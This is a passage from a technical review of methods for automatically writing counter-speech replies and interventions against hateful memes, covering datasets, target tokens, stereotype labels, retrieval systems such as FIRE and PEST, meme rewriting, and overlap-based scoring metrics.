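A reply written for the people attacked denounces the joke and shows them that others do not share its author's view. Disabled readers already know that effort won't get a wheelchair up a staircase, so they learn nothing from a correction. A reply such as "If you use a wheelchair and this turned up in your feed, the lazy thing here is the joke" is more useful to them.

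A public reply reaches all these readers at once, and a sentence that suits one can be wrong for another. "He probably tries harder than any of us" might soften the meme's author, but it accepts the meme's assumption that people should judge a disabled man by his effort. The intended reader therefore matters as much as the target, but none of the four methods of steering replies described below lets the user specify that reader.

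### The datasets that taught models to reply

CONAN, which dates from 2019 and covers hatred of Muslims, set the pattern for the field. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* describes how CONAN's creators asked specialists who already answered hate speech for non-governmental organisations to write replies in English, French and Italian.

Expert replies take time to write. Bonaldi notes that earlier datasets were either small and written by experts, or large but of limited quality because their creators copied replies from social media or used crowd workers. For Multi-Target CONAN (2021), which Bonaldi helped to build, a language model drafted hateful messages and replies about several target groups, and human reviewers checked and edited them.

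One reply in that dataset answers a claim that Britain needs no migrants by stating that first- or second-generation immigrants make up most of the National Health Service's staff. It gives no source, and "most" is very doubtful. A model trained on such replies can learn to imitate the style of a factual reply without learning which facts are true.

IntentCONAN (2023) and its successor IntentCONANv2 (2024) label each reply with its purpose, so that a model can learn to write the kind of reply requested. IntentCONANv2 has 13,973 replies to 3,487 hateful messages, about four per message. Its four strategies are informing, denouncing, questioning and being positive, and each has about 3,490 replies. Only 696 replies, or 5%, answer hatred of disabled people.

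These collections have a drawback for memes. Bonaldi deliberately used simple, stereotyped hateful messages to limit misuse of the data. A model trained on them learns to answer "disabled people are lazy", but that claim is not written in the wheelchair meme, so a system has to put the meme's message into words first.

Second, models trained on such data tend to be vague. Bonaldi found that they often wrote replies that would fit almost any hateful post. "Everyone deserves respect" would work equally well as a reply to the wheelchair meme or a joke about Muslims. To address this, and because models also produced plausible arguments that were not necessarily true, Chung, Tekiroğlu and Guerini (2021) drew on an external store of knowledge in *Towards Knowledge-Grounded Counter Narrative Generation for Hate Speech*. Later work has tried giving the model the target, the structure of the stereotype,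 the category of hate, or the strategy and emotion of the reply.

### Tokens for the group under attack

The simplest addition is the name of the target. *Beyond Generic Responses* (Chang, Dementieva and Fraser, 2026) adds tokens to a model's vocabulary to stand for particular target groups. As the model trains on replies that defend a group, it learns to associate the group's token with what those replies have in common. The token then steers the model towards similar content when it answers a new message.

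Chang and colleagues report that the tokens made replies markedly more relevant to the hateful message, particularly in small and medium-sized models, though larger models such as LLaMA-3 also benefited. Small models probably gain more because they are worse at identifying the target on their own.

TUM NLP's *Target-Aware Counter-Speech Generation* documents a model that appears to come from the same project at the Technical University of Munich. The researchers trained GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, on pairs of hateful messages and replies from the CONAN datasets. A token placed before each hateful message marks its target as migrants, people of colour, LGBT+ people, Muslims, women, Jews, disabled people or anyone else.

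On the main CONAN test set, the model scored 0.946 for whether its replies were valid counter-speech, compared with 0.980 for human-written replies. It scored 0.857 on sexist posts from another dataset. The documentation has no scores for the same model without the tokens, so these results show that the model works, but not how much the tokens help.

The model's replies also remained repetitive. On the main CONAN test set, they scored 0.419 for avoiding repetition, compared with 0.861 for the human replies. A token for disabled people identifies the group to defend but contains no information about stairs or effort, so the model could still produce the same general defence every time.

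### Fitting the reply to the scope of the stereotype

A reply can name the right group and still answer the wrong claim. Damo, Urios Alacreu and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Stereotypes*, label how broadly a message generalises:

- A universal claim allows no exceptions, as in "every Ruritanian is lazy".
- A majority claim is a general statement that allows exceptions, as in "Ruritanians are lazy".
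- An essentialist claim presents the trait as inborn or fixed, as in "Ruritanians are born lazy".

The difference affects which reply makes sense. One hard-working Ruritanian disproves the universal claim, but rebutting the majority claim takes evidence about Ruritanians in general. Rebutting the essentialist claim also requires another explanation for what the author thinks they have seen.

A second label gives the kind of trait: intellectual inferiority, moral or criminal threat, economic drain, physical discredit, cultural threat or cultural backwardness. The wheelchair meme implies a majority claim, that people in wheelchairs don't try hard enough, but laziness does not fit neatly into any of the six. The paper also doesn't list disabled people as a target group.

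The researchers took 496 hateful messages with human-written replies in English, Spanish and Italian, and had native speakers label the messages. They then gave several open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters different amounts of information and asked them to write replies. One condition gave only the message, and another added the underlying stereotype as a sentence, such as "disabled people are lazy". The others added the labels, with or without that sentence.

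Three native speakers of each language rated the replies that Ministral, the best model, wrote to 25 messages. Each score below is the average of ratings for six qualities, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The last column shows the total number of votes evaluators gave to their favourite replies across all three languages.

| Information given to the model | English | Spanish | Italian | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
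| Message only | 3.89 | 3.57 | 3.82 | 11 |
| Message and stereotype | 3.64 | 3.60 | 3.56 | 10 |
| Message and labels | 4.53 | 4.43 | 4.21 | 71 |
| Message, stereotype and labels | 4.63 | 4.34 | 4.68 | 133 |

Adding the stereotype alone had no consistent effect and lowered the scores in English and Italian. Adding the labels helped in every language. Weaker models generally gained more in the AI judges' scores. In English, EuroLLM rose from 3.35 to 4.30 with all the information, while Ministral rose from 4.56 to 4.88. Ministral had less room to improve, but its human ratings rose by more than its AI scores, from 3.89 to 4.63.

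The scoring favours long replies because the raters judged factuality by the number of specific facts, and cogency partly by the number of arguments. In one published example, the fully informed reply is more than twice as long as the reply written from the message alone, but a bystander scrolling through comments might prefer the shorter one.

The same example shows how a label can mislead. The message insults women who want an abortion, and the informed reply begins by denying that they are "morally weak" or criminals. Neither description appears in the message, so both probably came from the label "moral and criminal threat". If a system gave the wheelchair meme the label "economic drain", it might defend disabled people against an accusation about benefits that the meme does not contain.

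The model in this experiment received its labels from human annotators. They agreed well on scope in English (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.92) but poorly on whether a message expressed a stereotype openly, by implication or not at all (0.54). An automatic system would have to make that harder judgement itself, so its replies would probably improve less. The model also received the labels together, so the experiment doesn't show whether scope or the kind of trait mattered more.

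### FIRE: a category and evidence

FIRE, the system in *Counter with Evidence!* (Nath, Kumar and Chakraborty, 2026), produces its own labels by sorting messages into five categories, and it has a type of reply for each.

| Category | Mild example | Type of reply | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | "Ruritanians commit half of all burglaries" | Rebuttal with data and authoritative sources | Yes |
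| Conspiracy | "Ruritanians secretly run the banks" | Explanation of how such stories mislead | Yes |
| Stereotype | "Ruritanians are lazy" | Correction, counterexamples or a new way of seeing the issue | Yes |
| Dehumanising | "Ruritanians are vermin" | Reminder of moral, legal and social norms | No |
| Non-factual | "Ruritanians disgust me" | Appeal to empathy and social norms | No |

Suppose someone types out the wheelchair joke as "people in wheelchairs just don't make the effort". A small encoder first compares this sentence with about 3,900 labelled messages in a database. For each category, it averages the similarity scores of the few closest messages. If the three closest stereotypes score 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the three closest dehumanising messages score 0.75, 0.5 and 0.4, the averages are 0.70 and 0.55, so the system picks "stereotype".

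FIRE then measures how clear the choice is with a purity score, the share of the nearest messages overall that belong to the chosen category. Here the three nearest are a stereotype, a dehumanising message and another stereotype, so the purity is two thirds. If the score is below a set threshold, the system passes on examples from both categories.

An analyst language model with 1.7 billion parameters uses these examples to identify the target and category, explain its choice and write a search query. The system searches the web if the category calls for facts. A second model of the same size writes the reply from the analysis, the examples and any evidence. Only the encoder needs training.

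Two scores measure what FIRE is meant to improve. Category accuracy counts a reply as correct only if the system chose the right category and a separate classifier identified the reply as the matching type. Factuality measures whether reference evidence supports the reply's claims.

| System | Category accuracy | Factuality |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned (strongest baseline) | 0.632 | 0.810 |
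| FIRE | 0.702 | 0.969 |
| FIRE without web search | 0.664 | 0.832 |
| FIRE without the database | 0.599 | 0.795 |
| FIRE without the analyst | 0.507 | 0.620 |

The gain in factuality probably overstates FIRE's advantage. Baselines without retrieval were scored against evidence they had not been given, so a true reply based on other facts could lose points. The researchers also checked 100 searches and found that 92% of the evidence came from institutional or mainstream sources. That is reassuring about the sources, but it does not show that the replies used them correctly.

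Removing the analyst caused the largest loss, which supports the idea that analysing a message before answering it helps. But the analyst also writes the search query and the explanation, so the loss cannot be attributed to the category alone. Category accuracy also penalises any system that predicts categories poorly, even if its reply is good.

In a test with 30 evaluators, people also preferred FIRE's replies to those of a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters in 86% to 93% of comparisons, depending on the criterion. The dataset's reference replies are less independent evidence of quality, because Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote all but about the first 500 of the 4,784.

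In a published example, FIRE answers the claim that no Muslims are compatible with Western society by citing Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London. One person is enough to disprove a claim about all Muslims. The wheelchair meme is correctly classed as a stereotype, and the prescribed reply to a stereotype includes counterexamples, but a counterexample would work badly here. Citing a Paralympic champion would suggest that the man at the foot of the stairs could do more if he tried.

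### HiPPrO: strategy and emotion together

*Counterspeech the ultimate shield!* (Kumar, Bandhakavi and Chakraborty, 2025) presents the last method, HiPPrO, which controls the reply itself by taking a strategy and an emotion as input along with the hateful message. The researchers labelled each reply in IntentCONANv2 with one of five emotions (anger, disgust, joy, sadness or surprise). A denunciation of the wheelchair meme could be angry ("How dare you laugh at him?") or sad ("It hurts to see people laugh at him").

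HiPPrO uses prefix tuning, which leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small set of numbers that it reads alongside the text. Training has three steps. It first learns a prefix for strategy. It then freezes that prefix and learns a second one for strategy and emotion together, so that learning emotion cannot overwrite what it knows about strategy. The last step teaches the model to prefer human replies to its own, using the odds of each:

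odds = p / (1 − p)

loss = −log(σ(log(odds of human reply / odds of model's reply))).

Here p is the probability the model assigns to a reply. If the human reply has a probability of 0.6 and the model's own reply has 0.5, their odds are 1.5 and 1, and the loss is 0.51. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the odds are 4 and 0.25, and the loss falls to 0.06. The total loss is the ordinary training loss plus this loss multiplied by a weight.

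Separate classifiers checked whether the replies had the requested strategy and emotion.

| System | Strategy match | Emotion match |
|---|---|---|
| HiPPrO | 0.929 | 0.706 |
| DialoGPT | 0.714 | 0.571 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.545 | 0.790 |
| FLAN-T5, ordinary prefix tuning | 0.470 | 0.666 |

HiPPrO's advertised 38% gain in strategy match is a 38-point lead over GPT-4. Its lead over DialoGPT, an older conversational model, is 21 points. GPT-4 was better at matching the emotion. HiPPrO and ordinary prefix tuning use the same kind of language model, so learning in stages probably explains most of the gap between them. The final preference step raised strategy match only from 0.928 to 0.929, but it lowered the toxicity score from 0.111 to 0.087.

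The strategy classifier was 86% accurate on test data, so the 93% match partly reflects how well HiPPrO reproduces the cues the classifier uses. In a human test of 30 replies, evaluators preferred HiPPrO to GPT-4 prompted with examples in 85% to 91% of comparisons, but the sample was small and GPT-4 is an old model.

HiPPrO writes a reply using the strategy it is given, but it doesn't choose the strategy. Its training data has about one reply per strategy for each message, so the model learns how to denounce or question but not when to. For the wheelchair meme, a person or another program would still have to decide that a joke about a disabled man calls for a correction instead of a question.

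### How much the extra information helps

For written messages, giving a capable model the target alone seems to add little. In the HiPPrO tests, the inputs were only the message, the strategy and the emotion, yet a classifier matched GPT-4's replies to the right target 97.6% of the time and HiPPrO's 89.7% of the time. Most written hate speech names its target, so a strong model can identify it from the message. This fits the finding that tokens help smaller models most.

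A hateful message's category carries different information from its target. In FIRE's dataset, 73 of the 120 messages about disabled people are dehumanising and 41 are stereotypes, while a third of those about immigrants are misinformation. A system that considered only the target would often choose the wrong kind of reply. There is fairly good evidence that category and scope labels improve ratings of replies' specificity and argument, but the two studies that tested the labels also gave models longer instructions, examples or evidence. A fairer test would give some models plausible but wrong labels, to measure how much of the gain depends on correct labels.

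Correctly identifying the target should improve replies to memes more than replies to written posts, because a meme may not name the people it attacks and models often fail to identify them. The wheelchair meme, for example, never names disabled people.

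## Generating mitigation text for a meme

Most systems that respond to hateful memes first state the implied insult, then write an intervention, a short text explaining why the meme should not be shared. Others change the meme itself.

### MemeGuard's five questions

MemeGuard (Jha et al., 2024) was an early system for writing interventions, and later researchers use it as a baseline. It takes a meme and its caption text as input. A VLM describes the meme, and a language model writes the intervention from that description, without access to the image.

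The VLM, called VLMeme, is a version of the open model MiniGPT-4. General VLMs often struggle with the cultural references in memes, so Jha and colleagues added a small trainable layer and left the rest of the model unchanged. They trained the layer on MemeCap, a collection of memes with descriptions of what they mean. VLMeme then answers five questions about each meme, which cover:

- a detailed description
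- the societal bias it conveys
- the stereotype it conveys
- its toxicity and hate
- the claims it makes

For the wheelchair meme, good answers would mention the man at the foot of the staircase, prejudice against disabled people, the stereotype that they are lazy, the mockery, and the false claim that the man could climb the stairs if he tried.

VLMs sometimes drift away from the question, so MemeGuard filters the answers sentence by sentence. ImageBind, a model that produces comparable embeddings for text and pictures, encodes each sentence and the meme. The system keeps a sentence s about a meme m only if

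cos(s, m) > 0.5.

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. Jha and colleagues chose 0.5 because it brought the interventions closest to human-written ones. They had no other memes with interventions, so they seem to have tuned this value on their test memes. The filter may therefore do slightly worse on new memes.

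This kind of filter is poorly suited to memes. It should easily pass "A man in a wheelchair sits below a staircase," which describes the picture, but it might reject "The joke treats his disability as laziness," the most important sentence for a reply, because it describes nothing visible.

In the last step, the language model receives the remaining sentences and the caption in a prompt that describes the meme as toxic and requests an intervention. MemeGuard never checks whether the meme is toxic. With the sofa meme as input, the question about toxicity and hate would still assume that there was some, and the language model would still be told to object.

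### How MemeGuard compares with people

Jha and colleagues tested MemeGuard on ICMM (Intervening Cyberbullying in Multimodal Memes), their collection of 1,000 bullying memes in English or a mixture of Hindi and English. Trained annotators wrote an intervention for each meme, taking six to eight minutes per intervention. The researchers chose the best three of ten student volunteers after four rounds of practice on 20 memes each. Over those rounds, ratings of how well the texts captured the insult rose from 2.59 to 4.81 out of 5.

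Every intervention in ICMM has two sentences. One objects to what the particular meme does, and the other is a general statement that the researchers call "interventive filler". For the wheelchair meme, an annotator might write: "Laughing at a man in a wheelchair for not climbing stairs treats his disability as laziness. We should treat everyone with kindness and respect." The filler sentence would fit any meme in the collection. It averages 16.3 words and the specific sentence 14.7, so filler makes up more than half of a typical reference text.

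Human evaluators rated the interventions from 1 to 5 on four scales, including adequacy (whether the text reflects the stereotype in the meme) and informativeness (whether it adds background). The table shows how GPT-3.5 Turbo, the best language model in the test, improved as it received more information.

| Information given to GPT-3.5 Turbo | Fluency | Adequacy | Persuasiveness | Informativeness |
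|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption only | 4.79 | 3.60 | 3.32 | 3.57 |
| Caption and MiniGPT-4's answers | 4.81 | 3.82 | 3.47 | 3.61 |
| Caption and VLMeme's answers | 4.81 | 3.95 | 3.91 | 4.05 |
| Caption and filtered answers (MemeGuard) | 4.82 | 4.16 | 3.97 | 4.13 |
| Human-written text, for comparison | 4.98 | 4.87 | 4.46 | 4.91 |

MemeGuard closed a little over half of the persuasiveness gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo with only the caption and the human writers. Most of that gain came from training the VLM on memes, while the filter added only 0.06 to persuasiveness and 0.21 to adequacy. The choice of language model mattered even more. FLAN-T5, a much smaller model, scored only 2.24 for persuasiveness with the full system, well below GPT-3.5 Turbo with only the caption.

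The scores for human-written text come from annotators rating each other's work, so the comparison may favor the human writers. The persuasiveness scores also reflect only the evaluators' impressions, since nobody showed the texts to people who post such memes.

The published examples show how replies fail when the description misses what makes a meme hateful. Given only the caption of a sexist meme about a dishwasher, FLAN-T5 advised loading the dishwasher regularly. Another meme plays on Naina, a Hindi name related to eyes, to mock a girl whose eyes "don't work". FLAN-T5 did not identify anything hateful in it, even with MemeGuard's help. GPT-3.5 Turbo's reply criticised judging people by their appearance or accessories but did not mention physical ability. A similar reply to the wheelchair meme would criticise remarks about the man's appearance, although the caption is about what he can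 do.

### MemeSense: reasons before the intervention

MemeGuard depends heavily on captions, but some memes have none. Adak and colleagues built MemeSense mainly for memes that have little or no text, or whose harm is only implied. MemeSense identifies the social norms that a meme breaks before it writes an intervention.

The researchers collected 785 memes from Facebook, Twitter, Instagram and WhatsApp and kept the 484 that two annotators both considered harmful. GPT-4o then assigned each meme up to five of fifteen categories, gave a reason for each category, and wrote a reference intervention. The researchers corrected the output by hand. Two moderation professionals reviewed 40% of it and agreed with 96% of what they reviewed.

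Most of these memes are not hateful under the Facebook definition. Only 23 are labelled "hate speech", compared with 251 for inappropriate humour, 135 for vulgarity and 105 for sexual content. The wheelchair meme would probably count as both inappropriate humour and "body shaming", whose definition in the instructions includes insensitive references to disabilities.

MemeSense has three stages. First, the researchers trained LLaVA, an open VLM, to write the categories and reasons for a new meme. Second, they matched each training meme with up to four others, chosen for similar pictures, shared categories or both, and attached the reasons and interventions of those memes. Third, they trained another open VLM, Idefics2, to write interventions without needing such examples in its prompt. They did this with vectors like the steering vectors that Bhaskar and colleagues used for detection:

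new state at layer ℓ = old state + α_ℓ × v_ℓ.

Training adjusts only the vectors v and their weights α, to minimise

loss = KL(P with examples ‖ P without examples) − 0.5 × log(probability of the reference intervention).

P is the model's probability distribution over possible texts, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. The vectors therefore make the model write roughly what it would have written with the examples in its prompt. Leaving the examples out makes the prompt much shorter, so each query takes less computation.

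Most of MemeSense's interventions state that a meme "should not be posted publicly" because of some feature. For the wheelchair meme, the intervention would be something like "This meme should not be posted publicly because it makes fun of a man's disability." That would work as a private warning, but as a public reply it would come too late and give bystanders no argument about stairs or ramps.

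Adak and colleagues scored the interventions mainly by their similarity in meaning to the reference texts, a measure with known weaknesses.

| System | MemeSense memes with text | MemeSense memes without text | ICMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemeGuard | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Best other baseline | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| MemeSense | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.31 |

MemeSense led on every set, but its large lead on its own memes comes partly from the reference texts, which GPT-4o wrote, often with the same formula that MemeSense learned. People wrote the ICMM texts in a different format, and all systems scored lower there. The comparison also puts MemeGuard at a disadvantage, because the researchers rebuilt it with the same open models as MemeSense instead of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

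The study tests how the model performs when given wrong information, which the research on written replies did not do. Leaving out the categories when the model wrote its text lowered similarity by 0.03 to 0.04. Supplying random categories lowered it more, by 0.07 to 0.09 on MemeSense's own memes. The errors fit this pattern. Among 51 memes without text, the system wrongly called six safe to post, and it had first chosen the wrong category for five of them.

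Every meme in the set is harmful, so these tests cannot show how often MemeSense would object to a harmless one.

### PEST: deciding and writing together

PEST, which Rizwan and colleagues describe in a paper for the November 2026 ACM Multimedia conference, also handles harmless memes. It labels each meme, explains the label, and writes an intervention if the label is "hateful". One large VLM does all of this in a single answer. The researchers influence the VLM only through the examples in its prompt, without changing the model itself, so the method also works with commercial models whose internals are secret.

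Three small systems prepare the examples. Each is based on PaliGemma, a VLM with 3 billion parameters.

| Small system | Training memes | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Caption | 5,828 from MemeCap | What the meme means |
| Explanation | 8,370 Facebook memes, of which 2,982 are hateful | Why a meme has its label |
| Intervention | 299 from MemeSense | Reasons first, then an intervention |

Explanations for the hateful Facebook memes already existed. The researchers themselves wrote the 5,388 explanations for harmless memes, because a system given only explanations of hateful memes could hardly explain why a meme is harmless.

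The small systems add their texts to the labelled memes in the Facebook and MAMI training sets, and PEST stores the results. For each new meme, the caption system writes a description, and PEST retrieves up to eight of the most similar stored memes using SigLIP, a model that produces embeddings in much the same way as CLIP. The large model's prompt contains each retrieved meme with its label, description, explanation and, if it is hateful, intervention. The new meme follows with only its caption text and description, and the large model continues the pattern. The instructions specify about 30 words each for the explanation and the intervention.

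For the wheelchair meme, the stored examples would probably include other memes that show wheelchairs. A good answer might call the meme hateful, explain that it presents a physical inability as laziness, and advise against sharing it because the man cannot climb the stairs.

### What the examples contribute

Six researchers wrote reference explanations and interventions for 983 Facebook memes and 945 MAMI memes, about half of them hateful or misogynistic. GPT-4o reached a macro-F1 of 80.25 on the Facebook memes and 89.07 on MAMI with eight examples, and 75.89 and 86.33 without examples. The best earlier systems in the comparison scored 75.62 and 83.54.

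PEST's accuracy of 80.3% on the Facebook memes is good but not a record. RA-HMD and ProKDA, both trained specifically for detection, reached 82.1% and 83.5%. GPT-4o is also an old model by now, but *Small Cues, Big Consequences* concludes that newer models still do not fully solve the task without examples. It tested several models from 2026, including a preview of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 354 HarMeme memes.

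Rizwan and colleagues then removed parts of PEST to see what each contributed on the Facebook memes. Detection stayed about the same without any of the three small systems, as long as the prompt contained similar labelled memes. It fell by 4.36 points without examples, and by 3.55 points when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning instead. The improvement therefore comes from retrieving similar memes, not from the texts that the small systems add.

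Those texts affect the quality of the writing, which the researchers measured by its similarity to the reference texts. The table shows how much that similarity fell compared with the full system.

| Setup | Loss in explanations | Loss in interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Caption system only | 29% | 28% |
| Explanation system only | 0% | 28% |
| Intervention system only | 42% | 3% |
| Examples without any added texts | 34% | 29% |
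| No examples | 19% | 26% |

Each kind of text improved only when the prompt contained examples of the same kind. With examples of interventions alone, GPT-4o's interventions were almost as close to the references as with the full system. Its explanations were worse with examples that lacked explanations than with no examples. GPT-4o may have learned the format and tone of the reference texts more than it learned to understand the memes. That would still be useful if the references are good, but a higher score would not mean that a reply had identified the insult better.

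### Which model writes the best interventions

GPT-4o wrote the best explanations, but two smaller open models, Intern-VL3 and Pixtral, wrote interventions closer to the human ones. On the Facebook memes, similarity to the human interventions was 0.78 for Intern-VL3, 0.69 for MemeSense and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On MAMI, it was 0.85 for Pixtral, 0.84 for Intern-VL3 and 0.69 for GPT-4o. Two experts who compared samples of the texts also rated Intern-VL3 above GPT-4o on both datasets. They rated similarity of meaning, so their scores support the automatic ones but are weak evidence of which text would do more good.

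Intern-VL3's interventions use words such as "restricted" and "inappropriate", while GPT-4o's use gentler words such as "promote" and "understanding". Rizwan and colleagues find that the more negative texts match the references better. This makes sense for a private warning, since an instruction not to post a meme is likely to sound negative. GPT-4o's wording could be better for a public reply, but the study did not test the texts on readers.

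The comparison also leaves out the memes that a model missed. A model writes an intervention only for memes that it flags, and Intern-VL3 flagged 252 of the 485 hateful Facebook memes, while GPT-4o flagged 409. If a missing intervention counts as a similarity of zero, GPT-4o moves ahead, with an average of 0.47 over all 485 memes against 0.40 for Intern-VL3. On MAMI, Intern-VL3 stays slightly ahead by the same calculation, at 0.68 against 0.65. A platform could use GPT-4o to flag the memes and an open model to write the texts, though the study did not test this.

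The researchers also checked the texts for toxicity with Perspective API, which scores language from 0 to 1 and classes anything up to 0.3 as non-toxic. Interventions averaged from 0.07 for GPT-4o on the Facebook memes to 0.16 for Pixtral on MAMI. Explanations scored higher, up to 0.29, perhaps because they have to describe the insult. Low scores suggest that the language isn't rude, but they would not reveal a patronising reply such as "He probably tries harder than any of us", which contains no offensive words.

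PEST with GPT-4o takes six to seven seconds and costs about $0.0041 per meme, so checking a million memes a day would cost about $4,100 a day. Only the caption system has to run alongside the large model, because the texts for the stored memes already exist.

### Interventions for harmless memes

PEST also writes an intervention whenever it wrongly flags a meme. With eight examples, GPT-4o correctly classified 789 of the 983 Facebook memes, 409 of them hateful and 380 harmless. The published figures therefore imply that the other 118 of the 498 harmless memes received an intervention by mistake.

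| Test set | Memes flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of interventions for harmless memes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 527 | 118 | 22% |
| MAMI | 517 | 71 | 14% |

The share would be higher on a platform, where far fewer than half of all memes are hateful.

Reading the texts would not necessarily expose these mistakes, because an explanation and an intervention based on a wrong label can still agree with each other. Two annotators rated how closely GPT-4o's intervention matched its own explanation in meaning. On the Facebook memes, their ratings were 0.56 and 0.56 for wrongly flagged memes, and 0.54 and 0.56 for correctly flagged ones.

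The model might wrongly flag the harmless version of the wheelchair meme, captioned "some buildings just don't make the effort", if the retrieved examples lead it to flag any meme that shows a wheelchair. The person who posted it, perhaps a wheelchair user, would then receive a text about respecting disabled people.

### Writing a new caption

Rewriting a meme avoids some of the difficulty of persuasion because it gives the poster something else to share. The simplest method keeps the picture and replaces the words. Van and Wu (2023), in *Detecting and Correcting Hate Speech in Multimodal Memes*, gave LLaVA hateful Facebook memes and instructed it to write a caption for each that removes the hate and promotes a positive view of the image. The prompt identified each meme as hateful, so the model did not have to detect the hate itself.

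Seven people reviewed the rewrites of 50 memes, and a majority judged 46 of them free of hate. Individual reviewers accepted between 41 and 46. The sample was small, the researchers selected it themselves, and the reviewers judged only whether the hate was gone.

In one successful case, LLaVA replaced the word "black" with "beautiful" and turned the caption into a message about diversity. One of the four failures involved a meme attacking Shia men with a sexual stereotype about Muslims. LLaVA replaced its caption with one about enjoying delicious food, which did not account for Islam's dietary restrictions.

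The instruction to be positive can remove the joke along with the hate. For the wheelchair meme, the model might write "Strength comes in many forms". That isn't hateful, but someone who wanted to make people laugh has little reason to post it.

### Finding the part that carries the hate

Some memes can't be fixed with a new caption, because the picture itself is hateful. UnHateMeme, the 2025 framework by Van and Wu, therefore looks for the source of the hate first, using GPT-4o throughout:

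1. GPT-4o decides whether the image or the text is hateful alone, or whether only the combination is.
2. If one part alone is hateful, GPT-4o decides whether the hate comes from the image, the text or both.
3. To replace the text, GPT-4o writes a new caption that fits the image and has a similar tone.
4. To replace the image, GPT-4o describes a suitable picture in one sentence. CLIP finds the four closest matches in a collection of harmless images, and GPT-4o picks one.

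Before adding a new caption, other software locates the old lettering, traces its outline and fills in the background behind it.

When a meme is hateful only because of how its image and text combine, the framework makes two rewrites, one with new text and one with a new image. For the wheelchair meme, these could be its two benign confounders, one with the caption about buildings and the other with the photograph of the sofa. The sofa version is safe but no longer has anything to do with wheelchairs or stairs.

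Seven experts judged the rewrites, with at least three votes on each. Replacing the part that GPT-4o had identified removed the hate in 88.4% of cases, compared with 60.2% when the program chose the part at random. The rewrites were about equally coherent, at 84.5% and 81.8%, as expected, since both methods use the same prompts to write captions and pick images.

| Where GPT-4o located the hate | Rewrites | Free of hate | Coherent |
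|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 280 | 93.6% | 87.5% |
| Image | 38 | 86.8% | 76.3% |
| Both | 31 | 100% | 96.8% |
| Only the combination | 282 | 82.3% | 81.2% |

Van and Wu swap the table's counts for text and image in their discussion. The order in the table is more plausible, because the Facebook memes use licensed stock photographs, and 280 hateful stock photographs would be surprising.

GPT-4o judged that only 141 of the 490 hateful memes (29%) depended on the combination of picture and caption, while Kiela and colleagues designed the test set so that about 80% would. If Kiela and colleagues were right, GPT-4o's mistake would matter little, since changing either part should break a hateful combination. But replacing a randomly chosen part should then have worked for about 90% of the memes, assuming that the new parts were harmless, and it worked for only 60%. Either many of the captions are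 hateful without their pictures, or the new parts often left some of the hate in place.

Replacement failed most often in the last row of the table, which is some evidence for the second explanation. The prompt for new captions may contribute to these failures by asking for a similar tone. The wheelchair meme's tone is mocking, so a new caption that keeps it, such as "taking the scenic route", would still mock the man.

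The experts did not judge whether a rewrite was still funny or whether the person who chose the original would accept it. Both matter if the system is to offer rewrites to people before they post.

Researchers have rewritten memes for other purposes too. *Labels or Input?* (2025) describes 2,479 machine-generated benign confounders, which are neutral versions of Facebook memes used to test whether detectors rely on misleading links between images and text. *MER-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark for changing a meme's emotion, for example from angry to calm or from sad to happy, while keeping its subject and situation. The model plans a new caption and edits to faces, posture and atmosphere. Changing the emotion does not necessarily remove the hate. The wheelchair meme, for example, is already cheerful at the man's expense.

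### Counter-memes made by people

People also answer hateful posts with their own memes. Unlike a rewrite, a counter-meme appears alongside the original instead of replacing it. Aguilera-Carnerero, Becker and Scheiber (2025), in *Same tools, different target*, study counter-memes against Islamophobia and argue that the mechanisms that help hateful memes spread can also serve counter-speech.

Images and videos seem to attract attention. *Analyzing the hate and counter speech accounts on Twitter* (2018) reports that 145 counter-speech tweets, about 11% of those in the study, contained images or videos. These tweets received more likes than any other type of counter-speech, with a median of 2.5 and an average of 10. But 69 of them replied to just 12 hateful tweets that also had images or videos, so part of the difference may come from a few widely seen threads.

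*A feast for trolls* offers a closer look at which pictures work. *A feast for trolls* (2021) covers about 3,000 cat memes that people posted over 18 months in reply to toxic messages, choosing them from a dashboard. The designers used cats because they depict no real people or events and are therefore less likely to offend anyone by accident. The memes had three styles:

| Style | Example | Engagement rate |
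|---|---|---|
| Reconciling | Different-looking cats relaxing together, with "we're all purfect" | About 8% |
| Ridiculing | A bored, sleeping cat with "fascinating!" | About 5% |
| Reproaching | A staring cat with "troll!" | About 4% |

People chose ridicule most often, but the reconciling memes drew more engagement. Because they picked a cat meme to suit each message, the reconciling memes may have done better only because they went to friendlier users. Engagement also doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

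*The Right-leaning be Memeing*, an undated post from VOX-Pol, a research network on online extremism, warns that memes against extremism could be counterproductive. It also notes that memes travel across borders, whereas programmes against extremism usually work with particular local communities. A joke that suits one community may be unfunny or offensive in another.

Someone could answer the wheelchair meme by posting the same photograph with the caption "some architects just don't make the effort", which is almost the same as the rewrite. The rewrite prevents the original from appearing, but only if the poster accepts it. The counter-meme doesn't need the poster's agreement, but it leaves the original up and spreads the man's photograph further. Using a picture of a cat instead would avoid spreading his photograph, but could not show that the building needs a ramp.

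## Scoring generated replies

Researchers grade most generated replies without sending them to anyone. They use a program to compare each reply with one that a person wrote, or they have people or language models rate it. These methods are inexpensive and keep clumsy replies away from real users. The results for MemeGuard, MemeSense and PEST all come from such methods.

### Overlap with a reference reply

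The simplest scores count the words that a generated reply shares with a reference reply, usually one that a person wrote to the same message. ROUGE-L looks for the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has L words, the reference m words and the generated reply n words, then

ROUGE-L = 100 × 2L / (m + n).

BLEU comes from machine translation. BLEU-4 takes the shares of the reply's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four words that also occur in the reference, here called p₁ to p₄, and combines them:

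BLEU-4 = 100 × b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).

The factor b is 1 unless the reply is shorter than the reference, in which case it is e^(1 − m/n).

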